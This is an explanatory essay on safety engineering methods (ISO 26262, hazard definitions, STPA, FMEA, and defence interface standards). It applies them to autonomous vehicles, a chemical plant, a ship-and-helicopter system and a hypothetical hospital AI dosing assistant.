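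Regulators are starting to rely on ODDs too. The first global rules for fully autonomous driving have been approved (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A UN forum adopted them on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One of the two instruments, a draft UN Regulation, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and more than a fifth of them must object to block it.

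The other instrument, a global technical regulation, requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its ODD, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. A manufacturer could make that requirement easier to meet by choosing an easier ODD, so the description of the ODD needs as much scrutiny as the driving. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe rules that depend more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A GlobalAutoRegs list of topics that the original rules did not address includes a common scheme for describing ODDs. Without such a scheme, an inspector may struggle to compare two manufacturers' claims.

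### An item definition for the dosing assistant

The fields in ISO 26262 are a useful test, even though the standard doesn't apply to hospitals. The table shows them filled in for the dosing assistant, with the boundary around the model and the hospital software. In this example, the hospital uses the assistant only for adults.

| Field | Entry | Can the hospital complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Draft a medication order for an adult patient when a clinician asks | For the assistant, yes; for the model, no |
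| Operating modes | Drafting; unavailable, with clinicians writing orders themselves | Partly, as the provider may switch to a smaller model at busy times without saying so |
| Boundary | Model and hospital software inside; people outside | Yes |
| Interfaces | Patient details in; drug, dose, route and frequency out | Yes for the format, but not for everything staff may type into a patient's file |
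| Effects on other systems | Approved orders change the nurses' charts and the pharmacy's stock | Yes |
| Operating environment | Adult wards, recent weights and kidney results, a clinician who reviews each draft | Mostly |
| Known hazards | Wrong drug, wrong dose, missed allergy | Partly, as there are few earlier systems to learn from |

The hospital can enforce much of the operating environment, as a car enforces its ODD. The hospital's software can block a request for a draft if the patient is under 18, the recorded weight is a month old, or the drug isn't in the database. But it can't check whether the patient resembles the cases in the provider's tests, which is the condition that matters most for the model, because no field in the medical record measures that resemblance.

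The entry for the function also needs to be specific, because ISO 26262 judges a malfunction against what the designers intended. If the intended function is only "a draft order", a draft with twice the right dose isn't clearly a malfunction, because nothing broke and the model did produce a draft. The hospital could instead specify an order that follows the drug database's advice for the patient's weight and kidney function. A double dose would then be a malfunction that a pharmacist could recognise.

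The list of functions is harder to complete. The analysis of emergency braking can cover every function because there are few, and the control unit has no means of steering the car or opening a door. The model can translate, summarise a medical history, suggest a diagnosis and write computer programs. The hospital didn't install it to do any of these, but some could appear in a draft. If the frequency field accepts free text, the model might write "twice daily, and stop the warfarin" (warfarin prevents blood clots). It would then be advising on the patient's other medicines, a function that nobody has analysed.

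One reply is that the definition should list the permitted functions and treat everything else as behaviour to prevent. Braking controllers in cars are a good precedent. Their processors could run other programs, such as a chess program, but engineers don't analyse the hazards of those programs. Engineers specify what the processor should do, then inspect and test the software to show that it does.

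The comparison is limited because a processor runs a program that engineers can read, and the hospital has no equivalent for the model. A standing instruction such as "do nothing except draft orders" is a request, and testing can't show that the model will always comply. Conventional software around the model can restrict its output more reliably. The hospital could require the model to choose the drug, route and frequency from fixed menus and enter the dose as a number with a unit, and have its software reject anything else, including the advice about warfarin.

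Fixed menus can't stop the model from doing another job within the permitted format. When asked for an antibiotic order, it might respond to signs of heart failure in the patient's results by drafting an order for a diuretic. That amounts to diagnosis, which isn't on the list, but the output is a valid order. The hazard analysis can still cover this case, because analysts don't need to know why the drug is wrong. A draft with four fields can go wrong in a limited number of ways: it can contain the wrong drug, dose, route or frequency, belong to the wrong patient, arrive late, or not arrive at all. The hospital can judge how serious each failure would be for different patients, and how likely a clinician is to catch it, without knowing how often the model causes it.

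The reply therefore works for the dosing assistant, as long as conventional software enforces the list. It doesn't work for the model on its own, because a provider that sells to thousands of customers can't name the permitted functions for all of them. ISO 26262 has a separate route for components that suppliers develop before they know which item the components will go into. The reply also wouldn't work for an assistant with a free-text box, because the answers could contain any advice. If the hospital added such a box, it would have to reopen the definition, even if the model and every other part stayed the same.

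## How does a hazard depend on where the boundary is drawn?

Once engineers have defined a system, they can list its hazards, but industries define "hazard" differently. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, gives the broadest definition, "potential source of harm". Safety standards narrow this definition in different ways.

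### Four definitions

In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard, has a note limiting this definition to the ISO 26262 series. According to ISO (2018), the series does not cover fire, electric shock, toxicity and similar dangers unless malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems directly cause them.

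CENELEC's railway standard EN 50126, *Railway Applications* (2017), defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident, so a hazard doesn't have to involve a malfunction. An accident is an unexpected event, or series of events, that leads to death, injury, environmental damage, or the loss of a system or service.

The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Mishaps are normally unplanned, but the standard also counts environmental damage from planned events.

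*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. Under this definition, the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, though people in aviation often call the mountain itself a hazard when it is in the aircraft's path.

The table applies the four definitions to an electric bus, although only ISO 26262 was written for road vehicles.

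| Situation | ISO 26262 | EN 50126 | MIL-STD-882E | Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty charging controller overheats the battery, which could burn passengers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road debris punctures the battery, which could burn passengers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The controller cuts power to cool the motor, as designed, and the bus stops on a level crossing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
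| A software fault keeps every bus in the depot for a day | No | Yes | No | If the operator counts lost service as a loss |
| Staff drain toxic coolant into a stream during routine servicing | No | Doubtful | Yes | If pollution counts as a loss |
| There is a low bridge on the route | No | Arguably | Arguably | No, but driving towards it in a bus that is too tall is a hazard |

The level crossing example matters most for software, because the bus is in danger even though every part did what its designers intended. A team that looked only for malfunctions would miss the danger.

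The low bridge shows how much each definition depends on the boundary. EN 50126 and MIL-STD-882E refer to a "condition" without specifying which side of the boundary it must be on. Under ISO 26262 and Leveson's definition, engineers can't tell whether something is a hazard until they know where the item or system ends.

These two definitions also differ in how they account for the surroundings. The exposure scale in ISO 26262 lets engineers give a hazard a lower rating if vehicles are rarely in the situation where it could cause harm. Leveson's definition doesn't allow this, because engineers assume the worst situation from the start.

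### From losses to constraints

STPA starts with losses, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) define as involving anything that stakeholders value. The stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. The analysts agree which losses to prevent, draw the system boundary, and list the hazards that could lead to those losses. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. They model the system's controllers and look for unsafe control actions only after these steps.

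A death is a loss no matter who controlled its causes, so the list of losses doesn't depend on the boundary. But designers often can't prevent a loss directly, because it also depends on things they can't change. Leveson therefore looks for an earlier state that they can prevent:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

This is why she draws the boundary around the conditions that the designers have some control over. Engineers can eliminate a hazard only if they have the power to change it. She accepts that the choice is arbitrary and defends it as the most useful one. The systems thinker C. West Churchman used a similar test to decide what counts as part of the environment.

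### The chemical plant

Leveson's main example is a chemical plant near a town. The loss is the death or injury of residents. For that to happen, the plant must release toxic chemicals, the wind must carry them towards people, and the people must fail to get away in time. Nobody controls the wind, and local or state government may control where people live and how well the town prepares for an emergency. The plant's designers control only the release, so the release is the hazard.

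Written in the form that Leveson and Thomas recommend, the first step of the analysis looks like this:

| Entry | Statement | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | Residents die or are injured | |
| Hazard H-1 | The plant releases toxic chemicals | L-1 |
| Constraint SC-1 | The plant must not release toxic chemicals | H-1 |
| Constraint SC-2 | If the plant releases toxic chemicals, its operators must detect the release and limit the harm | H-1 |

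SC-1 restates the hazard as a condition to prevent. SC-2 states what must happen if SC-1 is violated. Neither specifies a solution, such as a particular gas detector, because doing so this early could rule out better ones.

Leveson and Thomas also explain what not to list as a hazard. A leaking valve is a cause of the hazard, and a team that starts from the valve may overlook releases that happen while every valve works. Wind blowing towards the town is a state of the environment rather than of the plant. Toxic chemicals in the plant's tanks could lead to a loss, but the plant can't rule out their presence if it needs them to make its product. For the same reason, a hazard in air traffic control is two aircraft flying too close together, rather than aircraft being in the air.

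A release that blows out to sea and hurts nobody is still a hazard, because in the worst case the wind would have blown inland. Leveson calls such an event an incident. Assuming the worst case also keeps the list of hazards valid as the surroundings change. A plant may open in empty countryside and later have thousands of neighbours. An estimate of likely deaths based on the original population would then be wrong, but H-1 would be the same.

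Under this rule, designers still have responsibilities outside the plant. Leveson expects them to give the authorities the information needed to plan for an emergency. She also recommends analysing the larger system of plant, town and government, which adds zoning laws, evacuation and medical treatment as ways to prevent the loss.

Starting the analysis with the larger system can also be cheaper. Engineers might control a hazard during a rocket launch through the spacecraft's design, the launch site, the launch procedures, or a combination of these. If they analyse only the spacecraft, they may have to make compromises in its design that a change at the launch site would have avoided.

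### Declaring less under one's control

The rule gives engineers hazards they can act on, but it also lets companies shorten the list by redrawing the boundary. Suppose the plant's owner sells its storage tanks to a contractor, which runs them on the same site, and the owner redraws its boundary to leave them out. A leak from the tanks is no longer a state of the owner's system, so it is no longer one of the owner's hazards, even though the neighbours are in as much danger as before.

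One reply is that the owner must still assume a worst-case environment, which now includes the tanks, so it must assume that they leak. If vapour from a leak could reach the owner's furnace and explode, operating the furnace without protection against that vapour becomes a hazard. The owner can't dismiss this hazard by pointing to the contractor's good maintenance record, because it can no longer rely on tanks it has moved outside the boundary.

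This reply rules out wishful thinking, but it doesn't require anyone to prevent the leak. The owner will protect its furnace, but nobody will list the leak as a hazard unless the contractor does its own analysis. Someone must also decide how bad the worst case is, and a company that wants a short list of hazards can choose a mild one. It could also claim that the plant can't work without a dangerous state, such as having forty tonnes of a toxic chemical in storage, when the process needs only two.

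The wording of the rule offers some further protection, because Leveson and Thomas include in the system anything over which the designers have "some control", which is much broader than ownership. The owner chose the contractor and negotiated the contract, so it could have required a leak detector. It therefore has some control over the tanks, whatever its safety documents say. Leveson also holds designers responsible for safety requirements that the designers of a larger system pass down to them. Both arguments are strongest when someone outside the company can enforce them.

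According to Leveson, developers and their customers in most industries choose which hazards to consider. The US Department of Defense, however, requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including accidental launch and inadequate security. A European technical report on railway signalling (SIST, 2007) instead makes the railway authority responsible for identifying hazards and setting a tolerable rate for each. The resulting list defines the safety interface between the signalling system and its operational environment, and a supplier can't remove a hazard from the list by redrawing its own boundary.

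An outside authority may still overlook a hazard, but it gains nothing by leaving one out to reduce the supplier's work. The worst-case assumption is therefore a useful check on an honest company, but if a company has a reason to shorten its list of hazards, someone else needs to set or review that list.

### Hazards of the dosing assistant

For the dosing assistant, the main loss is a patient's death or injury from a medicine, or from not getting one. The table shows how the hazards change with the boundary.

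| Inside the boundary | Hazards | Worst-case environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model, hospital software, clinician and ward procedures | The ward gives a patient a higher dose than their weight and kidney function allow; the ward gives a medicine meant for someone else; the ward omits a necessary dose | The patient is too frail to survive the mistake |
| Model and hospital software | The assistant shows a draft with a dose above the drug database's limit for the patient; the assistant shows a draft based on another patient's record | The clinician approves the draft and the nurse follows it |
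| Model alone | No dosing hazard that holds for every use | Depends on what the customer builds |

"Wrong dose given" is a hazard only when the boundary is drawn around the ward, so that the system includes the people who give medicines. With the boundary around the software, the hazard occurs earlier, when the wrong draft appears on the screen. The wrong draft is a hazard even if the clinician notices the mistake, just as a toxic release is a hazard even if the wind blows it out to sea.

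When the hospital analyses the software alone, it must list wrong drafts as a hazard, even though a clinician checks every one. The clinician is outside that boundary and, under the worst-case assumption, might approve anything. The hospital can count the clinician's review as a safeguard only when it analyses the ward, which includes the clinician.

"Wrong dose given" can't be a hazard of the model alone, because the model only returns text. "The model returns an excessive dose" is a better candidate, but it is a hazard only if the model's job is to draft medication orders. In that job, the hospital must keep excessive doses off the clinician's screen. But a novelist might ask the same model for a scene in which a poisoner writes a lethal prescription, and the hospital's software team might ask it for excessive doses to test the dose checker.

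Leveson describes a similar problem with automatic doors. A door that won't open can trap people in a burning building, but a door that opens on a moving train can kill someone. Nobody can tell which behaviour is dangerous by examining the door alone, and she concludes that engineers must work down from the hazards of the whole system to those of its parts, because they can't work up from the parts.

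### What a model with no fixed use controls

Closing on someone is a hazard of the door almost everywhere, and a general-purpose model may have a few such hazards too. Few customers would want it to reveal private information from its training data, or to give a stranger workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The provider can influence both through training and testing, so it can reasonably treat them as hazards of the model. But most of what can go wrong, including a wrong antibiotic dose, is not a hazard of this kind.

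For everything else, the two tests that kept the chemical plant's list sensible no longer work. Almost any output could lead to a loss in the worst case, because some customer could connect the model to an infusion pump or a crane. Engineers would normally shorten such a list by removing states that the system needs for its purpose, but they have no basis for identifying those states when a model has no fixed purpose.

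A general-purpose AI model seems to fit only part of the definition of a "generic product" in CENELEC's railway standard. A generic product is independent of any particular application, but its functions, interfaces and external conditions must be predefined. The standard's examples include the motors that move railway points and the counters that detect a train's axles. A point motor does the same job wherever the railway installs it, so its maker can list ways it could fail at that job. A model provider can define the interface, but customers decide most of the model's functions.

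The provider does control some things in every use: which version of the model answers a request, whether customers can keep using an old version, and whether they are told about a change. The provider can prevent "the model behind the hospital's requests changes without notice" without knowing anything about antibiotics. Such a change could lead to harm if the hospital relies on tests of the old version. Strictly, it is a hazard only for customers whose systems can hurt someone, but the provider can prevent it in the same way for every customer.

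Preventing that state wouldn't make the drafts correct. The hospital still has to define the dosing hazards itself, because it knows what the drafts are for, and then work out what it needs from the model. The provider is more like the chemical plant's designers dealing with the town. It can't write the hospital's safety plan, but it can supply information the hospital needs for it, such as how often the model confuses units or ignores a kidney result in the provider's tests.

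## What does an STPA control structure place inside the system?

After listing the hazards that designers need to prevent, analysts use the last three steps of STPA to find who or what could cause them. They draw a control structure, a model of who controls what. They then look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and for reasons a person or machine might give those commands.

### Authority instead of wiring

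A control structure consists of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about the results. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It has a control algorithm for deciding what to do and a process model, which is its belief about the state of the process. On an airliner, for example, the automatic braking system applies the wheel brakes after landing. Its process model includes whether the aircraft has touched down, and it gets this feedback from switches that detect weight on the wheels.

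Most systems contain many control loops, which analysts stack in order of authority. Air traffic control goes above the flight crew, the crew above the automation, and the automation above the brakes. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. The automation controls the brakes, but it is also a process that the crew controls.

The diagram at first leaves out the equipment that carries a command. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through a console, a network switch, a transmitter and a satellite, but Leveson and Thomas draw it as one arrow and add the equipment only when they look for causes. They also distinguish control from influence. When a crew declares an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the crew has no authority over them, so the declaration counts as feedback. A control arrow doesn't mean that every instruction is followed,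 since a crew may refuse one that would endanger the aircraft.

Because the arrows stand for authority, the diagram can include any person or organization that has it. A manager who sets priorities, an airline that writes operating procedures and a regulator that certifies aircraft are all controllers. In the handbook's example of a regulated industry, companies and government fill most of the page, and the operating process, with its human and automated controllers, is one box in the bottom right corner. How much of this to include depends on what the analysis is for, and a first version may even show parts of the environment.

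The analysts draw the system boundary before they build the control structure, so the structure doesn't determine where the boundary goes. Building it makes them identify every controller inside the boundary with authority over the process, and the information each one needs. If the braking system has to release and reapply the brakes during a skid, it needs feedback about wheel speed to detect that the aircraft is skidding. According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a serious flaw, such as a controller with no feedback, feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, or two controllers that can give conflicting commands.

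### Unsafe control actions

Analysts take each control action in turn and ask when it could lead to a hazard. STPA recognises four ways, shown here for automatic braking:

- The controller doesn't provide the action. The system fails to brake after landing.
- The controller provides it when it is hazardous. The system brakes during takeoff.
- The timing or order is wrong. The system brakes too long after touchdown.
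- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The system releases the brakes while the aircraft is still going too fast to taxi.

The last of these applies only to actions that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas call the list "provably complete", but its categories can be subdivided. For example, providing a hazardous action includes braking too hard, too gently or on one side only.

Each entry must include the context, because braking is necessary after landing and dangerous during takeoff. The context must be the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "Brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" already includes a cause, and analysts who write that may not look for others. Analysts assume the worst case here too, so they keep an entry even if a pilot can override the system. As with hazards, they then turn each entry into a constraint, such as "the system must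 not brake during a normal takeoff."

### From unsafe actions to loss scenarios

A loss scenario describes how an unsafe control action could occur and lead to a hazard. The controller might break down, its control algorithm might be wrong, or another controller might give it an unsafe command. Its process model might also be wrong, in which case analysts trace the error back through the feedback. The feedback may have been false, late or missing, or the controller may have misread or ignored it. Analysts also look for scenarios in which the command was right but had no effect, as when the brakes lock on and the aircraft slides along a wet runway.

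A Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012 shows why process models matter. According to Leveson and Thomas, the aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind and the weight switches didn't activate. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, therefore wouldn't deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. A search for broken parts could easily miss the causes of this accident, which were that the automation had no sign that the aircraft was on the ground and the pilots believed that the reversers were working.

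### The dosing assistant as a control structure

For the dosing assistant, drawing the boundary around the whole ward gives the most informative diagram. The controlled process at the bottom is the patient's drug treatment. The nurse controls it directly by giving or withholding each dose, and sees how the patient responds. The clinician is above the nurse. She approves, changes and stops orders, and gets feedback from the nurse's notes and laboratory results. She also controls the assistant, since she requests drafts and can edit or reject them. The dose checker has narrow authority, because it can keep a draft off her screen. Hospital managers are at the top. They set staffing and prescribing rules, receive incident reports, and can switch the assistant off.

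The model provider also belongs in the diagram because it controls updates. Adding it shows two of the flaws that Leveson and Thomas describe. The provider has authority over the model but gets no feedback from the ward, and the hospital, which does get that feedback, has no authority over the model.

The next table applies the four questions to one control action, the clinician's approval of an order. It uses the ward's three hazards: too high a dose (H-1), a medicine meant for someone else (H-2) and a missed dose (H-3).

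| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The clinician doesn't approve an antibiotic order when the patient has a serious infection | H-3 |
| Provided when hazardous | The clinician approves a dose that is too high for the patient's current kidney function | H-1 |
| Provided when hazardous | The clinician approves an order based on another patient's record | H-2 |
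| Wrong timing or order | The clinician approves a new order before stopping an old one for the same drug | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because approval is a single act; if a course runs too long, the unsafe action is a missing or late "stop order" | |

The clinician could approve a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys because the approval screen shows an old test result. At nine in the morning, the clinician asks for a draft order for an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The hospital's software collects the latest kidney result, a normal one from the day before, and the model drafts a normal dose. Someone calls the clinician away. At twenty past nine, the laboratory sends a new result showing that the patient's kidneys are failing. It goes into the patient's file, but the approval screen still shows the draft and the details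 collected at nine. The clinician comes back at ten, sees a normal kidney result beside a normal dose, and approves the order. The dose checker, which ignores kidney function, has already passed the draft. The nurse gives the dose, and the drug builds up in the patient's blood and harms the patient.

The laboratory, the model, the checker and the nurse all did what they were supposed to do. The clinician's decision was also reasonable given what she believed about the patient, but that belief was forty minutes out of date because the new result never reached the screen where she made the decision. The remedy is a new requirement for the prescribing system, which would do much more than telling clinicians to be more careful. When the clinician presses "approve", the system must check the patient's file again and withdraw the draft if a relevant result has changed.

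### Where does a general-purpose model go?

In the assistant as described so far, the model isn't a controller of the treatment, because it has no authority over the clinician or the nurse. The clinician gives the assistant a command and receives a draft in return, so the draft goes on an upward arrow as feedback. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, influence alone isn't control, so this holds even if the drafts strongly influence a clinician who approves nearly all of them.

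Small changes to the hospital's software would give the model other roles. If repeat orders for paracetamol went straight to the nurse's chart, the model would be a controller for those requests, because its output would be the order. The model would be a source of feedback about the patient if the approval screen also showed its summary of the patient's test results. One model could have all these roles in a single morning, depending on what the clinician asked for.

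STPA can represent this because its boxes stand for functions. Leveson and Thomas advise labelling a box "Autobrake Controller" rather than "Single Board Computer". Similarly, the hospital can draw a "draft writer", a "repeat prescriber" and a "results summariser" as three boxes, although one model does all three jobs. The hospital should also draw every arrow that its software permits, even if the model rarely uses it. If any request can produce an order that nobody approves, the model has the authority to issue orders without approval, and the analysts have to examine that authority.

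Drawing separate boxes can hide the fact that they share a model. If the model misreads a kidney result, it may draft too high a dose and also write in the summary that the patient's kidneys are fine. A clinician who checks the draft against the summary would take their agreement as confirmation, even though both come from the same mistake. The analysts need to record that the boxes share a model, and the hospital should show the laboratory's own figures beside the draft.

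The AI model's process model is harder to analyze. Engineers choose the variables in a braking controller's process model, such as "aircraft has landed", so analysts can take the list from the specification and ask how each one could be wrong. The hospital knows what it sent to the AI model but has no specification of what the model infers from it. The provider can't supply one either, because training produced the parameters and nobody assigned them meanings like "this patient's kidneys are failing".

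STPA has always included people, and nobody can read a clinician's beliefs off a specification either. Analysts suggest a false belief that would explain an unsafe action, then look for ways the feedback could have produced it. They can do the same for the model. For example, it may be treating an old kidney result as current. The hospital can test this by sending the same case several times, changing only the date or the value. If the dose never changes when it should, the model isn't using that information properly.

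This works for the beliefs that analysts think of. With clinicians, analysts can draw on long experience of how tired or hurried people make mistakes, and can interview the person afterwards. They have much less experience of how models fail, and an update could make their findings out of date. The hospital could require the model to state the kidney result it used, but a correct statement wouldn't prove that the model used that result to work out the dose. Analysts can list possible errors in the model's process model, but they have little basis for saying the list is complete.

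### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Of the older methods, researchers most often compare STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst using FMEA starts with the individual parts, works out how each could fail, and follows the effects up to the whole system. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that FMEA and other traditional methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money.

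In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out that many of those evaluations came from people who had helped to develop STPA. The paper compares the two methods on a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another then applied FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at the STPA results.

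FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 from STPA, because two of the STPA entries each covered two from FMEA. That leaves 8 found only by FMEA and 11 found only by STPA. (The paper's text gives the STPA-only count as 9, but its list of matches shows 11.) Many of these, such as a missing signal from the collision controller, would be causes rather than hazards by Leveson's definition, so the study compares two lists of things that can go wrong.

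Each method found hazards the other missed. STPA found that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason. FMEA found that the switch from automatic to manual braking could fail, and it gave that failure one of its highest risk scores. STPA described causes more fully, especially late or missing messages, but it has no step for scoring risks. Neither method found any hazards from human error, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to the driver's small role in the system. By their rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same time.

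This evidence contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything FMEA does, but it can't show which method is better. Each method had only one analyst, and the STPA analyst had five years in safety research while the FMEA analyst had twenty years in industry. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem. Four analysts each applied a different method to an imaginary manual-handling job, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms, but this may be because its analyst was the most skilled. Teikari, of the Finnish research centre VTT, reports in a review of methods for nuclear control systems that STPA found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. The safest conclusion is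 that STPA adds to an FMEA but doesn't replace it.

### Different analysts, different answers

Two teams that draw different control structures for the same hospital may find different problems, but Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect. If a team labels a control action as feedback, it won't consider that action when listing unsafe control actions, but when it writes the loss scenarios, it will ask what happens if the feedback is missing or late. So even if the model's role is uncertain, a team should find the excessive dose whether it calls the draft a command or feedback. This doesn't help a team that leaves out a controller. If the provider isn't in the diagram, there is no arrow to prompt a question about updates.

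Expertise matters too, and experience with the method may not be enough to make results repeatable. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested whether analysts who repeated an assessment got the same results, and how well those results matched a standard. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. One remedy is to combine several people's work. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of a different systems-based method, individuals performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's analyses. Pooling may also help with STPA. A hospital could try it by having a pharmacist,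 a nurse and a software engineer each fill in the table of unsafe control actions before they compare answers.

STPA also has no fixed stopping point, and the paperwork grows quickly. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) takes more than a dozen pages to list unsafe control actions for the start of a flight alone, and about twenty more to describe the scenarios behind six of them. Sulaman and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier work by Fleming and others that analysts should refine a cause only until they find an effective way to deal with it, though someone still has to judge what counts as effective.

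The rule is useful for a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. If the hospital gives the dose checker limits that depend on current kidney function, and tests that they work, its analysts can stop asking why the model might draft too high a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, because the checker will block the draft whatever the reason. The checker won't block the wrong antibiotic at a permitted dose, so for that error the analysts have to keep looking for causes inside the model, the part of the system they can inspect least.

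## Who analyses the interfaces when several organisations build the system?

A control structure can show a whole system on one page, but several organisations may have built the parts. Each organisation can analyse its own product thoroughly and still miss a hazard that arises only when someone connects that product to another company's. Armed forces often face this problem, because one ship carries equipment from many suppliers. British and American defence standards deal with it largely through contracts, which state who must analyse what.

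### Supplying a system and analysing it

Defence Standard 00-056 separates what a contractor delivers, called the scope of supply, from what it must analyse for safety, called the scope of analysis. In the October 2023 issue, the UK Ministry of Defence defines three levels of analysis:

- Under a full scope, the contractor analyses everything it delivers, including the interfaces with other systems.
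- Under a reduced scope, it analyses only some parts or aspects of what it delivers, such as maintenance.
- Under an enhanced scope, it also analyses things that it doesn't deliver.

In Part 2 of the standard, the UK Ministry of Defence gives guidance on when to use each level of scope. A full scope suits a contractor that knows enough about how the armed forces will use its equipment. An enhanced scope suits a system integrator, a company that makes separately built systems work together. The integrator may have to analyse a system it did not help build. The other companies on the project may then need only a reduced scope. Whatever the scope, a named person at the ministry remains accountable for the risk to life.

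Suppose the ministry buys a support ship from one company and an unmanned helicopter from another. The helicopter lands on the ship's deck, guided by the ship's data on the deck's position. If both contracts have a full scope, both companies must analyse this link and may use different figures, but if both have a reduced scope that leaves out the link, neither company will analyse it. Safety committees, which bring together the ministry and its contractors, are the main safeguard against such gaps. When companies work on connected systems at the same time, the systems' committees should cooperate and adjust the scopes of analysis.

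### Recording assumptions

Each contractor has to define its system, including the system's purpose, boundaries and environment. It also has to list any known systems that will connect or interact with its own, whether or not they exist yet. The duty covers only known systems, so the shipbuilder must list the helicopter if the ministry has told it about the purchase, but it can't list an aircraft that the navy will choose ten years from now.

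The contractor must also keep three kinds of record about its technical interfaces. The table shows invented entries for the ship and the helicopter.

| Record | Shipbuilder's entry | Helicopter maker's entry |
|---|---|---|
| What others need to know to connect the system safely | The layout of the deck and the position of the radar | The amount of clear deck the helicopter needs |
| What the contractor assumes about other systems | The helicopter's electronics can withstand the ship's radar | Deck data are never more than 0.2 seconds old |
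| What others may assume about the contractor's system | Deck data are never more than 1 second old | The helicopter can land while the deck rises or falls at up to 2 metres per second |

Comparing the entries exposes two problems. The shipbuilder assumes that the helicopter can withstand the radar, but the helicopter maker hasn't promised this. The companies also disagree about the age of the deck data. If the deck is rising at 2 metres per second, the largest errors in its position are:

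- with the delay the helicopter maker assumes, 2 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.4 m
- with the delay the shipbuilder allows, 2 m/s × 1 s = 2 m

The helicopter could therefore hit the deck while its computer still calculates that it has two metres left to descend. Neither system would have broken down or violated its own specification.

Under the standard, a contractor must assess the information it receives about interacting systems and take steps to resolve any inconsistencies. It must also reconcile the assumptions at the boundary so that the whole is safe to operate. If the ship is already in service and hard to change, the helicopter maker might have to program its aircraft to predict the deck's movement. Alternatively, the navy could allow landings only when the deck is moving at 0.4 metres per second or less, so that a one-second delay would cause an error of no more than 0.4 metres. The contractors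 need the ministry's agreement to such changes, which may go beyond either contractor's responsibilities. The speed limit, for example, would prevent the navy from landing the helicopter in rough seas.

The ministry can tailor the standard by adapting or removing clauses to suit a contract. Its guidance marks all three kinds of record as mandatory, along with the duty to assess other companies' information and take steps to resolve inconsistencies. But it lets the ministry tailor the separate duty to reconcile assumptions so that the combined system operates safely. A contract could therefore require two companies to discuss a mismatch without making either responsible for the combined system. That is reasonable if an integrator has that responsibility, but the ministry needs to check that one does.

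The ministry acknowledges that the scheme "will not be infallible", because contractors can foresee only some of the ways others will use their systems. It aims to limit the risk of unsafe interactions without overburdening contractors. People can also record only the assumptions they know they are making. The helicopter maker's engineers may be so used to fresh data that they don't realise they are assuming the data is fresh. Analysts need to examine the interface itself to find the assumptions that nobody recorded.

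### Finding hazards at an interface

The American standard MIL-STD-882E describes that search in more detail. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version from September 2023 as the latest. A working group has considered revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a civilian one, according to slides by DeLuca, but the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in May 2026.

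The Department of Defense sets out the analyses as numbered tasks, which bind a contractor only if the contract names them. Otherwise, only the definitions and general requirements apply. These require the contractor to look for hazards at interfaces, including interfaces with people, but give much less detail than the tasks about how.

Task 204, subsystem hazard analysis, covers one part of a system. For the helicopter's flight controls, analysts would examine how components fail, what mistakes people make, and how the components depend on one another. Task 205, system hazard analysis, covers the whole helicopter, including the interfaces between its subsystems. Analysts look for single causes that disable several parts at once and check whether any safety measure has created a new hazard.

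Task 209, system-of-systems hazard analysis, covers the helicopter and the ship together. It identifies hazards that exist only when the two systems operate together. The contractor must trace each hazard to a place in the design, an interface, the data involved and the organisations or people with a stake in it. The contract must state which systems to include, so the buyer decides how far the analysis extends. All three tasks treat people as parts of the system that receive inputs and produce outputs, so the officer who gives the order to land is included.

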